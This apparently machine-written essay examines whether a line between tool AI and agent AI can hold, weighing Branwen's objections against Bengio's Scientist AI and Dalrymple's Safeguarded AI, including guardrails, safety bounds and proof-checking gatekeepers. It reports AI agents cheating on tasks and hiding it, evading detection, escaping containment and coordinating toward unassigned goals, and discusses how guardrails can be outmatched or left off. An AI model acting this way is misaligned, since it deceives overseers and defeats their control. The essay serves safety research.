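# Scientist AI, Tool AI and Safeguarded AI: can a line between tools and agents hold?

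## The objection that tools turn into agents

Tool AI gives people information or does bounded tasks for them, and pursues no aims of its own. An agent chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. Software that shows a driver three routes home is a tool in this sense, and a self-driving car is an agent. Researchers who worry about losing control of very capable AI worry mostly about agents, and several have looked for a way to get the benefits of such AI from something closer to a tool.

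Three proposals of this kind stand out. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a "Scientist AI" that learns only to estimate how probable statements are and so never acquires goals. David "davidad" Dalrymple, who designed the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, would let an AI act only within limits proved safe using a mathematical model of the world. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants the law to keep an AI system off the market until its makers show they can control it.

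All three proposals face the older objection that no line between tools and agents will hold for long. Its standard statement is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen first published in 2016 and has since expanded. The objection combines several claims that people tend to make together, and some are much stronger than others.

### Karnofsky's tool and the first replies

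In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to build an agent with reliably benevolent goals. The wiki entry *Tool AI* on LessWrong, the forum where most of this argument took place, credits him with coining the term. A forum user reposted the relevant passage as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

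Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. It considers many routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the result changes a setting or ignores it. Nothing in the software gains from tricking the driver. Karnofsky then generalised the example into a two-step program:

1. From a fixed data set *D*, calculate which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*.
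2. Either summarise the calculation for the user, with the likely consequences of *A* and the runners-up, or execute *A*.

Both programs share step 1, which contains all the intelligence. The tool then displays the result, while the agent executes it. On this picture, a programmer who can separate scoring from execution can have a superhuman planner without writing the code to carry out its plans. Karnofsky thought that practically all existing software already worked this way or could. He also distinguished his tool from an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, because the oracles in the literature of the time were agents with drives of their own, which their keepers hoped to contain by confining them.

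He anticipated two rejoinders. The first was that an AI able to improve itself must be an agent. He replied that people could run a self-improvement process for a set number of rounds and get a better tool at the end. The second was that gathering data is already action. He replied that the tool takes *D* as given. If more data would help, the program can print a proposal for collecting it, and people can gradually stop reviewing such proposals as they learn which ones are safe.

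Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, answered in June 2012. His main complaint was that the two-step description leaves out the hard parts. No program can score every possible action, so step 1 has to be a clever search, and the plans it finds depend on how it searches as well as on *P*. Step 2 is worse, because the actual explanation for a chess computer's pawn move is a tree of billions of positions, and a recommended DNA sequence may rest on a protein-folding prediction that no human can check. If the program instead picks explanations that users will understand and believe, it is choosing its words for their effect on a listener, which means it has started to choose actions by their outcomes. In one example from that exchange, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The machine answers that death is certain and near, and the patient despairs and dies, which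 makes the forecast true at no cost. Yudkowsky also doubted that tools are the normal case, since cars adjust their fuel mix and computers reallocate memory without anyone's approval.

Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* (2014) argues that a tool's plans could themselves create an agent. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the tool itself, which is clever, fast and perhaps improvable. For almost any goal, then, a very good plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan need not be that explicit. It might involve copying the software onto another machine, or getting people to consult the tool constantly and do whatever it advises. A commenter objected that a tool told to do one finite thing and stop would stop. Armstrong replied that "suggest a plan and stop" places no limit on what the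 plan contains.

That reply seems right but limited, because a person still has to read the plan and carry it out, and a scoring rule that counted risk would give such a plan a lower score. Armstrong claimed only that the result holds in a toy setting and called extending it to real systems a longer project. Yudkowsky's point about explanations is a stronger objection because it requires only that a tool's makers reward it for being persuasive, not that the tool produce an exotic plan.

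### Branwen's two arguments

Neither reply says that people would *prefer* agents. Branwen does, on two grounds, and the first is economic. Suppose that a person overseeing a trading algorithm accounts for half the time that each decision takes. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when a fraction *p* of a process becomes *s* times faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

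With *p* at one half, an algorithm ten times as fast makes the whole process 1.8 times as fast, and one a hundred times as fast makes it 1.98 times as fast. No algorithm can more than double the speed while the human remains. The faster the algorithm gets, the more speed the trading firm gives up by keeping a human in charge. At the start, removing the human doubles the speed. Once the algorithm is ten times as fast, the human takes up ten elevenths of the total time, and removing the human makes the process eleven times as fast.

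Branwen adds that the overseer may stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they only picked among the program's suggestions, and by about 2007 human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. The US Air Force struggled to hire enough pilots to watch over its drones. YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. The lead researcher called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, and said the new system could lead users toward a different state instead of recommending more of what they knew. The example supports both sides of the argument, since people might not want a recommender to lead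 users in this way.

The economic argument applies only where speed is valuable. A week of expert review, for example, adds little time to a three-year drug trial. Branwen grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in places, and insists only that the pressure to adopt them never goes away.

Branwen's second argument, which is less obvious but which he thinks more important, is that agents will be smarter because choosing is part of learning. Suppose a program must find the point between 0 and 1 where a label flips from "no" to "yes", to within a thousandth. It needs about a thousand examples if they are drawn at random, but only ten if it can pick each one, because it can then halve the interval every time. Branwen cites results in which the number of examples required for an error ε drops in this way, from the order of 1/ε to log(1/ε).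 He then finds the same gain at every level of a neural network. Attention mechanisms choose which parts of the input to spend computation on. Other methods choose how long to keep computing, which examples to train on, how large each training step should be, and even what architecture the network has. At the outermost level, the program chooses experiments. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional strength by predicting human moves, but became superhuman only when it played against itself, because self-play took it into positions that no human record contained.

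The list stretches the word "action" a long way. A network that selects which words of a sentence to attend to does nothing to the world, and Karnofsky's tool could use attention, adaptive computation and automatic architecture search and still be a tool. Only the last level, where the program runs experiments outside the computer, conflicts with the definition of a tool. Karnofsky's answer still works there in principle, since the tool can propose the experiment and a person can run it. This takes longer, so at that level the argument from intelligence largely becomes the argument from Amdahl's law.

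Branwen also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always decline to do anything except communicate, and then it is a tool. Agents are therefore a superset of tools. Where action is no help an agent matches the best tool, and where action helps it does better. If *T* is the set of ways a tool can behave, *A* the larger set open to an agent, and *V* the performance of a way of behaving π, then

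max *V*(π) over *A* ≥ max *V*(π) over *T*.

This is true if, as Branwen says, the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration. But the inequality compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and nobody can deploy either. Training finds some member of the set, not necessarily the best, and a larger set can be harder to search. (Branwen says elsewhere in the essay that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.) *V* also doesn't measure safety. If it measured harm instead, the same reasoning would show that the worst agent is at least as harmful as the worst tool, which is why people wanted tools in the first place.

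The essay's last claim is that there is, in Branwen's words, "no hard Cartesian boundary between an algorithm & its environment", only layers that a program can model and control to a greater or lesser degree. He too uses Google Maps as an example. Drivers who follow its directions change the traffic, sometimes for the worse, as when a recommended shortcut clogs. Google tests variants of the product on its users, keeps what raises usage and revenue, and collects fresh data from the phones of the people it has just redirected. A footnote concludes that Google Maps may be a "secret agent" with a hidden reward. Karnofsky had already conceded that one can fit a goal to anything's behaviour, but Branwen's point is stronger because here the consequences feed back into the design. Without that feedback, most of the case for calling Google Maps an agent would disappear. Bengio's proposal is an attempt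 to remove this kind of feedback.

### What prediction does and what reinforcement adds

Branwen expected systems that choose their own data to beat systems that learn from a fixed dataset, but the language models that followed learned mostly from fixed datasets. The computer scientist Boaz Barak based a reply on this in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023). He compared a pretrained language model to a forklift, which lets its driver out-lift any weightlifter but has no plans of its own. The model is trained to predict the next piece of text, and any human or artificial agent that uses it borrows its strength. Barak put the predictor's share of the computing work at 99.9%, with a small amount of further training and prompting to turn it into a chatbot or a stock trader. Prediction takes up most of the work because nobody can run trillions of training steps if each one has to wait for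 the result of an action in the world.

Barak denied only that intelligence and agency have to come from the same source. He did not dispute that agents are useful or that companies would build them, and he did not argue that humans must stay in the loop. One commenter agreed that prediction mostly yields intelligence without agency, but pointed to AutoGPT, a 2023 program that called a language model in a loop and carried out its suggestions. This kind of software, called a scaffold, is ordinary code that feeds queries to a model and acts on its answers.

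Events since have strongly supported the economic half of Branwen's case. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), reports that OpenAI's chief executive expected agents to "join the workforce" in 2025, Microsoft built a developer conference around them, and Google demonstrated an agent that learns a task by watching it once. By late 2026 agents were a mass product. In October, Meta's chief executive said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its agent, Muse, within a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). On 2 December OpenAI opened its own agents, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026), Dots browse, send email and make purchases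 through accounts the user connects.

Research has also moved toward agents. This is more surprising, because a result such as a proof is pure information, just the sort of thing one would ask a tool for. In December 2026 Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. A team of AI agents produced it under the guidance of a mathematician, Carlo Pagano, as Radar Digital reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

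The evidence on where the intelligence comes from is more mixed and much newer. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, took a position close to Barak's, arguing that the many methods of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki proposed that laboratories track, and perhaps agree to limit, a model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text it has not seen. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December that the measure takes no account of the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives these figures for four OpenAI models.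 A lower loss means better prediction.

| Model | Prediction loss (approx.) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, but their scores differ by 22 points. Ben Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four models but ranks third in score. Text prediction therefore accounts for less than 99.9% of the ability, whatever its share of the computing cost.

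How much smaller depends on the period. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's data as showing that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pretraining. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that since about February 2026 OpenAI's prediction score has improved about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. Vladimir Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, made a direct estimate for models with public weights by fitting the capability scores of 19 reasoning models to their prediction scores and release dates. Among models that predict equally well, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. So roughly half of the progress came from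 something other than better prediction, with an error range from 35% to 75%, though Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading laboratories' closed models.

Losing half would disappoint anyone who hoped that a pure predictor would give up nothing. But this doesn't show that the half from outside prediction requires an agent acting in the world. Much reinforcement learning rewards a model for correctly solving problems in mathematics or code, and the finished model can go on to do nothing except answer questions. Whether such training also gives the model goals is a separate question.

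### Four objections under one name

It helps to pull the objection apart here, since an answer to one part may do nothing for the others.

The *definition* form of the objection is that agency comes in degrees, so any line between tool and agent is arbitrary. Branwen's layers are the best case for it. Commenters under Armstrong's post gave an informal version, arguing over robot vacuum cleaners, thermostats and driverless cars, and one of them allowed that the concepts are clear at the extremes and muddy in the middle. This is the weakest of the four forms. The exact age of majority is arbitrary, but children still differ from adults. A rule needs a line that someone can apply and others cannot easily game, but the line does not have to match a natural boundary.

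The *emergence* form holds that a system trained only as a tool may develop goals anyway. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Branwen quotes at length, worried that a powerful enough search for answers would start to plan its own search, and might think of acquiring more computers or removing people who could interrupt it. *Aren't AIs just tools?* gives observed cases, such as a Claude model that cheated on programming tests and, by users' accounts, hid the cheating. These cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because developers had already trained such models by reinforcement to get tasks done. Branwen's own observation about GPT-3 is more relevant. GPT-3 learned only to predict text, but it could play the part of an agent convincingly because its training text was full of agents. Playing a part on request is still less than having a goal, and Bengio and his critics disagree mostly about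 how much less.

The *conversion* form of the objection is that anyone can turn a capable tool into an agent by adding a little outside software, even if the tool is harmless on its own. In Karnofsky's two-step program, the tool and the agent differ only in the last instruction. AutoGPT demonstrated the conversion in practice, and Barak accepts the point outright. Armstrong adds that the tool's own advice might be to convert it. Training alone cannot answer this objection, so the answer has to lie in who holds the model and what they may connect it to.

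The *competition* form holds that agents are more useful and learn better, so tools lose out to them even if no tool turns into an agent. Millions of people now use agents, which supports the first claim, and perhaps half of recent progress supports the second. Karnofsky responded to an early version, which held that teams racing for power would choose agents, by saying that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe ones. That was a fair answer in 2012, when nobody was trying to launch one.

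## Bengio's Scientist AI: a predictor trained without goals

In September 2026, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described AI agents that had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and worked together toward goals nobody had given them.

Bengio worried about such behaviour before these incidents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) attribute it to the two main stages of current training. A language model first learns to imitate text written by humans, who are agents that sometimes lie and mostly want to stay alive. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for results, and staying switched on helps it achieve almost any result. Scientist AI drops both stages. It learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it, and no reward depends on the effects of its answers.

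### Theories, and a machine that averages over them

The 2025 design has two parts. A *world model* generates theories that might explain the data, each one a set of causes and effects written as statements in ordinary or formal language. It weighs them by Bayes' rule:

weight of a theory ∝ prior × likelihood

The likelihood is the probability that the theory gives to the data. The prior halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down, so it favours short theories. The second part, an *inference machine*, is a neural network that takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the answer's probability, averaging over the theories by weight. Suppose one theory, with weight 0.7, gives a drug a 90% chance of working, and the only other theory, with weight 0.3, gives it 20%. The machine should estimate 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69%. Ordinary training often settles on one of several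 theories that fit equally well, which makes the model more confident than the evidence justifies.

Bengio and colleagues use the game of Go to explain the division of labour between the world model and the inference machine. The rules fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network. Branwen took AlphaGo's self-play as evidence that a program has to act to excel. Bengio's team points out that AlphaGo generated those games from the rules, so the exploration happened inside a model. A good world model could likewise generate as many practice questions for the inference machine as the computers can handle.

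The comparison with Go makes the design look somewhat more promising than it is, because the rules of Go are known exactly, unlike the rules of the world. The team admits that this approach has done less well where a system must learn its world model, and that the methods it hopes to use had so far handled only short theories in narrow fields. For real experiments, the system would rank proposals by how much each is likely to reduce its uncertainty, and people would run them. Karnofsky proposed much the same arrangement, and this one would add the same delay.

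### Three pillars of agency

Bengio's team accepts the definition form's premise that agency comes in degrees, and builds the design around it. In their account, agency has three pillars, and a system can have more or less of each.

- *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but has none.
- *Goal-directedness* is preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities prefers nothing, though it acquires a preference if its makers arbitrarily count one class double.
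- *Intelligence* is the ability to gain knowledge and reason with it.

Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but is designed to have no goals. Its affordances are also limited to reporting a probability, a restriction that would remain if the AI turned out to have goals.

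This works as an answer to the definition form, because engineers can greatly reduce a quantity without knowing exactly where it becomes dangerous. But the two restrictions are less independent than they look. A probability that a million people read can move a market, so the channel is narrow only in format. The team calls the system's affordances minimal because each question has one correct answer, which leaves the system no freedom in what to report. That holds only if training has brought the network to the correct answer. A network that still makes errors has some freedom over which errors it makes. Both restrictions therefore depend on what training produces, which is the subject of the emergence form.

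### The first defences against emergent goals

The 2025 plan starts with a fixed training objective. A reinforcement learner can raise its reward by changing its surroundings, whereas Scientist AI can improve its score only by changing its own parameters to fit a static dataset. The objective also has a single best solution, which fixes every answer a perfectly trained system gives, except when a question assumes something impossible. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero and any answer fits, so a hidden preference could determine the answer. The system should therefore refuse questions with contradictory assumptions, and those with nearly impossible assumptions if harm could follow.

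Forecasts can also change what they forecast, as when a predicted election result discourages voters. To avoid this, users can ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. This removes the incentive to steer, but the resulting forecast is for a world in which it stayed secret, and many people see the forecasts of a widely used system. As another defence, the system keeps no memory between queries. The same question always gets the same answer, and a plan cannot carry over from one question to the next unless the questions contain enough clues to rebuild it.

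The last defence is the prior, which penalises a theory with a hidden agenda because the agenda takes extra bits to describe. Ten extra bits cut the prior by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and a working plan for deceiving people would take far more than ten. A theory can offset a ten-bit penalty if it makes the data 1,024 times more probable. Theories about human writing will often offset their penalties this way, because human writers do have agendas. This is harmless in itself, since a theory can describe people who scheme without scheming itself. The more serious gap is that the prior applies to theories in the world model, while a goal might form in the weights of the inference machine. The team replies that the network has limited computing power, so any scheming would reduce its accuracy elsewhere, but adds that this threat needs more research.

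### Recording who said what

In the summer of 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues followed up with *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The paper deals with one component, the Predictor, which estimates how probable statements are, and changes both the data it learns from and the rules for training it.

The change to the data, which the team calls contextualization, separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The dataset records only direct measurements, proven statements and the outputs of executed programs as facts. It records everything else as something a named source said at a certain time. In one of the team's examples, a Flat Earth Society page states that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The dataset records as fact only that the society wrote this. Whether the Earth accelerates upward becomes a hidden variable, and the Predictor must estimate its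 probability while explaining why someone wrote the sentence. A second network, the Explainer, proposes other hidden causes, such as the author's motives.

This is meant to address the weakness that GPT-3 exposed by imitating agents convincingly. A language model trained on threats can continue a threat. The Predictor should instead give the probability that a certain person would make one, and users should be able to ask it whether a claim is true. But nobody has yet specified the program that would sort the world's text in this way. Bengio and colleagues list its requirements but give no algorithm. They also assume, without testing it, that the Predictor will learn to handle "X is true" in subjects where its training data contains almost nothing except claims.

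### Training that ignores consequences

*Consequence-invariant training* changes the rules so that nothing in the training process may reward or select a Predictor for what its answers cause, or would cause, after release. Developers may not, for example, choose between two saved versions by checking which did better in use. The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, and developers may penalise it for wrong forecasts. Observations made after release can enter the dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

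The user testing that Branwen described at Google Maps breaks this rule. A company whose code follows the rule could still break it by continuing with whichever Predictor its customers liked best. A company under commercial pressure would find this the hardest part of the rule to obey.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version. Training should treat a Predictor and its reshuffled counterpart alike, for any reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past unchanged and swaps only futures that were equally probable beforehand. In their example, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast itself sets the odds, anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4. Every forecast in that range comes true, so a Predictor with a preference could steer the number toward, say, +5 without ever being wrong. A Predictor that respects the mirror symmetry between left and right cannot,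 because any pull toward +5 would have to come with an equal pull toward −5. It could still steer toward zero, which is its own mirror image. The symmetry therefore rules out many hidden goals, but not all. The team requires it of the training process rather than of each Predictor, because a half-trained Predictor will almost certainly violate it.

### The safety bound

A training process without a preference could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, and the main theorem concerns how likely this is. The designers specify a harmful event *H*, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. They run the Predictor behind a guardrail, which withholds any answer that, by the Predictor's own estimate, would raise the probability of *H* too much. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, despite the guardrail, releasing its answers raises the probability of *H* beyond a set limit,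 compared with never answering. A dangerous Predictor therefore generally has to underestimate harm repeatedly, in ways that fit together.

Now sort all possible Predictors into bands with nearly equal training loss, meaning that they are about equally far from the ideal answers. Two quantities matter:

- *R*_shell is the share of dangerous Predictors in the worst band, when the networks have random starting weights.
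- *C*_bad is the most by which training multiplies the dangerous share within any band.

Theorem 5.26 states that at every step of training

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

The proof is short. In each band, the dangerous share after training is at most *C*_bad times the share before, which is at most *R*_shell. An average over bands cannot exceed the highest band's value.

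The bound's usefulness depends on how much training can multiply the dangerous share. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *R*_shell is one in a trillion. If training multiplies the dangerous share by no more than 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a billion. If it multiplies the share by up to a billion, the bound rises to one in a thousand. At a trillion, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The theorem still allows a *C*_bad of a trillion, since it requires only that *C*_bad be finite.

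So the conclusion depends on *C*_bad being small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but do not prove. They reason that no training signal points toward the dangerous Predictors, so training could favour them only if being dangerous happened to correlate with something the optimiser responds to, such as the slope of the loss. They suggest looking for such correlations among Predictors with equal loss. This is a sensible test, but they concede that nobody can directly compute either factor in practice.

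The case for a small *R*_shell has a similar gap. In the team's example, a chatbot can cause severe psychological harm only if the guardrail wrongly passes 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The team labels the number illustrative and notes that the theorem does not assume independence, but without independence the number means very little. A network doesn't compute its 10,000 answers separately, so one flaw, such as treating warm and flattering messages as safe, could produce all the errors at once. If one network in a million had that flaw, *R*_shell would be at least one in a million. The team allows for this in an appendix by counting only the *independent* errors that a harm requires, and warns that harmful Predictors may be far less rare if harmful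 errors barely affect the loss.

### Inner optimisers, self-fulfilling forecasts and hidden knowledge

The flaw that most worries safety researchers is an *inner optimiser*, a process inside the trained network that pursues a goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues reply that it would either show up in the Explainer's written reasons or have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors, which the bound already counts whatever the cause. That is correct, but counting such a Predictor as dangerous does not show that it is rare, and an inner optimiser is the kind of single cause that would coordinate thousands of errors. The team also has a fallback argument that does not rely on *C*_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the ideal answers, and its safety would then depend only on whether a guardrail using those answers would be good enough. Every real system would operate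 before that point, which is the period the bound is meant to cover.

The 2026 answer to self-fulfilling forecasts is more practical than the earlier one. The Predictor treats the release of a forecast as an event with its own effects, and a forecast is consistent if it remains correct after people have seen it. More than one forecast may be consistent. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published figure is 5%, but a 90% chance if the published figure is 90%, because depositors panic. Both forecasts are accurate, so someone has to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues give the choice to the scaffold, which must follow written, audited rules, such as preferring the forecast with less harm. The system as a whole still picks between futures, but people can read the code that does it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), an outside paper that supports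 the programme, also locates the problem in the scaffold.

The team claims only partial success on hidden knowledge, the problem that a model's answers may not reflect what it has worked out internally. The Explainer has to state its reasons in plain language, and those reasons have to improve the predictions, so an explanation that doesn't help scores lower. This method can't reveal anything the network represents but can't express in words.

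The bound also does not cover honest mistakes. It measures harm by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available data, so the Predictor cannot detect a hazard that the data do not reveal, and the theorem does not account for it.

It is harder to establish how much of this has been put into practice. Bengio launched his organisation, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine article from November 2026. Canada and Germany have since promised up to 300 million dollars more, according to PR Newswire's *LawZero 获加拿大与德国最高 3 亿美元联合资助承诺*. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) presented the safety argument as support for an AI that monitors and blocks other models. Bengio and colleagues report no experiments to support the argument. They leave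 it to future work to test contextualization, to test whether the Predictor is suitably cautious, and to estimate *R*_shell for any specific threat. They note that red-teamers could refute a claimed value by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but that failing to find them would not confirm it.

### The loop that makes an agent

An honest Predictor without goals can still be used to build an agent, as Bengio's team described in 2025. A program queries the Predictor about what an agent would do next to reach some goal, takes that action, adds the result to the next query, and repeats. The loop supplies the goal, the memory and the means of acting, and each answer may still be accurate. The 2026 bound does not cover this, because it excludes misuse and the safety of agentic scaffolds.

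Bengio and colleagues also don't want to forbid all such loops. They put whatever agency a system needs into the scaffold, so that its goals are in auditable code instead of learned weights. In 2025 they suggested that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails attached, would be a good starting point for building safer agents. They are therefore less committed to tools than the name "Scientist AI" suggests.

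What they offer against dangerous loops is the guardrail, a Predictor that checks each proposed action. Suppose an agent wants to install a software patch at a hospital, and two theories about the patch are equally likely. On the first, it is harmless, and the chance of a serious breach stays at its usual 1%. On the second, it opens a hole, and the chance rises to 19%. The guardrail averages the two and gets 10%. The odds of a breach have gone from 1 to 99 up to 1 to 9, which is eleven times higher. If the limit is a doubling of the odds, the guardrail blocks the patch. A system that had settled on the first theory would have let it through, although the evidence favoured neither. (The figures are invented, but the rule, which compares the odds after acting with the odds after abstaining, is the one in the 2026 paper.)

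Averaging gives less protection when the alarming theory is unlikely. If the second theory has a weight of 1%, the average risk is 1.18% and the guardrail allows the patch. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* proposes a more cautious rule for cases where the evidence supports a range of probabilities. Under this rule, the guardrail uses the highest probability to decide whether to act, abstain or defer. Actions that each pass the limit can also create a large risk together. Ten actions that each multiply the odds by 1.5 would all pass, but if their effects compound, they raise the odds nearly 58-fold, turning a 1% risk into about 37%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and say that designers must check, or assume, that a whole series of approved actions stays safe.

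The guardrail also must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find ways around it. Early evidence on guardrails in general is mixed. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports experiments in which agents received risk predictions as optional advice or as a binding veto, and the guardrails did not always make them safer. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes surrounding the Predictor with independent checks and operational controls, so that safety does not rest on a single forecast.

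All of this assumes that whoever runs the agent wants a guardrail. The guardrail is part of the scaffold, and anyone with the Predictor's weights can write a scaffold without one. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures alone cannot deal with this, and call for security around the system, legislation and international treaties. A company that keeps the Predictor on its own computers can impose the guardrail on every customer, but only until someone steals the weights or trains a rival system without a guardrail.

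## Davidad's Safeguarded AI: limits proved around an agent

Dalrymple's design lets a capable AI act as an agent, even to run a power grid, but only within limits proved safe in a mathematical model of the task. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee, whereas Bengio's guardrail estimates the risk of an action.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) laid out the plan for ARIA and started from a weakness of testing. Developers test a model on a finite list of questions, but users can then put it in scaffolds that call it in ways no test covered, and there are even more possible scaffolds than possible prompts. Developers therefore learn little from a clean test result about the agents people will build from the model. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covers every plausible starting condition, even if there are infinitely many.

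### How the gatekeeper works

Dalrymple calls the system that enforces these limits a gatekeeper. Building and running one goes roughly as follows:

1. Experts in the task, with AI assistants, write a world model and a specification of what counts as safe. People audit both.
2. Developers fine-tune a powerful AI into a controller for that one task, in a form that is easier to verify.
3. An AI searches for a certificate, which is evidence that the controller meets the specification in the model.
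4. A small trusted program checks the certificate.
5. While the controller runs, a monitor compares incoming data with the model. If they stop fitting, a backup controller takes over.

One of Dalrymple's examples was balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid. This cost Britain £7 billion in 2022/3, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), which announced £59 million for the programme over four years. The specification would compare the AI with doing nothing:

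probability (harm if the AI acts, but no harm if it does nothing) ≤ limit

Suppose, using illustrative numbers throughout, that the limit is 1 in 100,000 per day and "doing nothing" means leaving today's rules in charge. In the model, a hospital loses power on 10 days in every 100,000 under today's rules. The AI would prevent eight of those blackouts but cause three on days when today's rules would have kept the power on. Total blackouts would fall from ten to five, but the AI would still fail because the three new ones exceed the limit of one. The rule stops a controller from trading one person's safety for another's, but it can also exclude a controller that would save lives overall.

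Some things, such as when people will charge their cars, have no reliable probabilities. For these the model can give a range, say 0 to 2 gigawatts of charging demand, and the proof must hold for every value in that range.

The certificate might be a rule that gives every state of the grid a score. No score is below 0, every harmful state scores at least 1, and under the controller the score never rises on average from one moment to the next. By a standard theorem of probability, the chance of ever reaching a harmful state is then no higher than the starting score. If the score is 0.00001 at the start of the day, the controller meets the limit. Finding such a rule for a whole grid could take an enormous search, but checking a proposed one is much easier.

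The backup controller is there because nobody can simply switch off the software that runs a grid. It performs worse than the main controller, perhaps by keeping expensive reserves running, but its guarantees cover more situations. Switching to it helps only if a mismatch between the grid and the model shows up before it causes damage, and if the backup can recover from whatever state the grid is in by then.

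### Checking the output instead of the producer

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turned the plan into a general framework. Its 17 authors include Bengio and Tegmark. A system fits the framework if it has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which supplies a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Each component comes in grades. A world model may be a black-box simulator that a network has learned, a set of causal models that experts have fully audited, or a model proved faithful to the laws of physics. Verifiers range from ad hoc testing at level 1 to a proof that people can read and check at level 10. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can at least measure how much of the space of possible cases it has not yet covered.

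The framework doesn't require the AI to be interpretable or built in a particular way. This is the programme's best reply to the objection that tools turn into agents. If safety depends on checking the output, it matters much less whether a tool or an agent produced it. Nobody has to decide where agency begins, and if a system has developed its own aims, its actions must still pass the check.

The most forceful case for proof is in *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), which argues that no machine, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood. Finding a proof is hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, but a complete checker for the proof language Metamath takes only 300 lines of Python. Their scheme allows AI to write the program and the proof, but not the checker.

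They expected the finished programs to be ordinary code, because the workings of neural networks are too messy to verify. AI would write this code by extracting what a neural network had learned. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy case in which a network learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned the network into Python, and the verification language Dafny then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training set.

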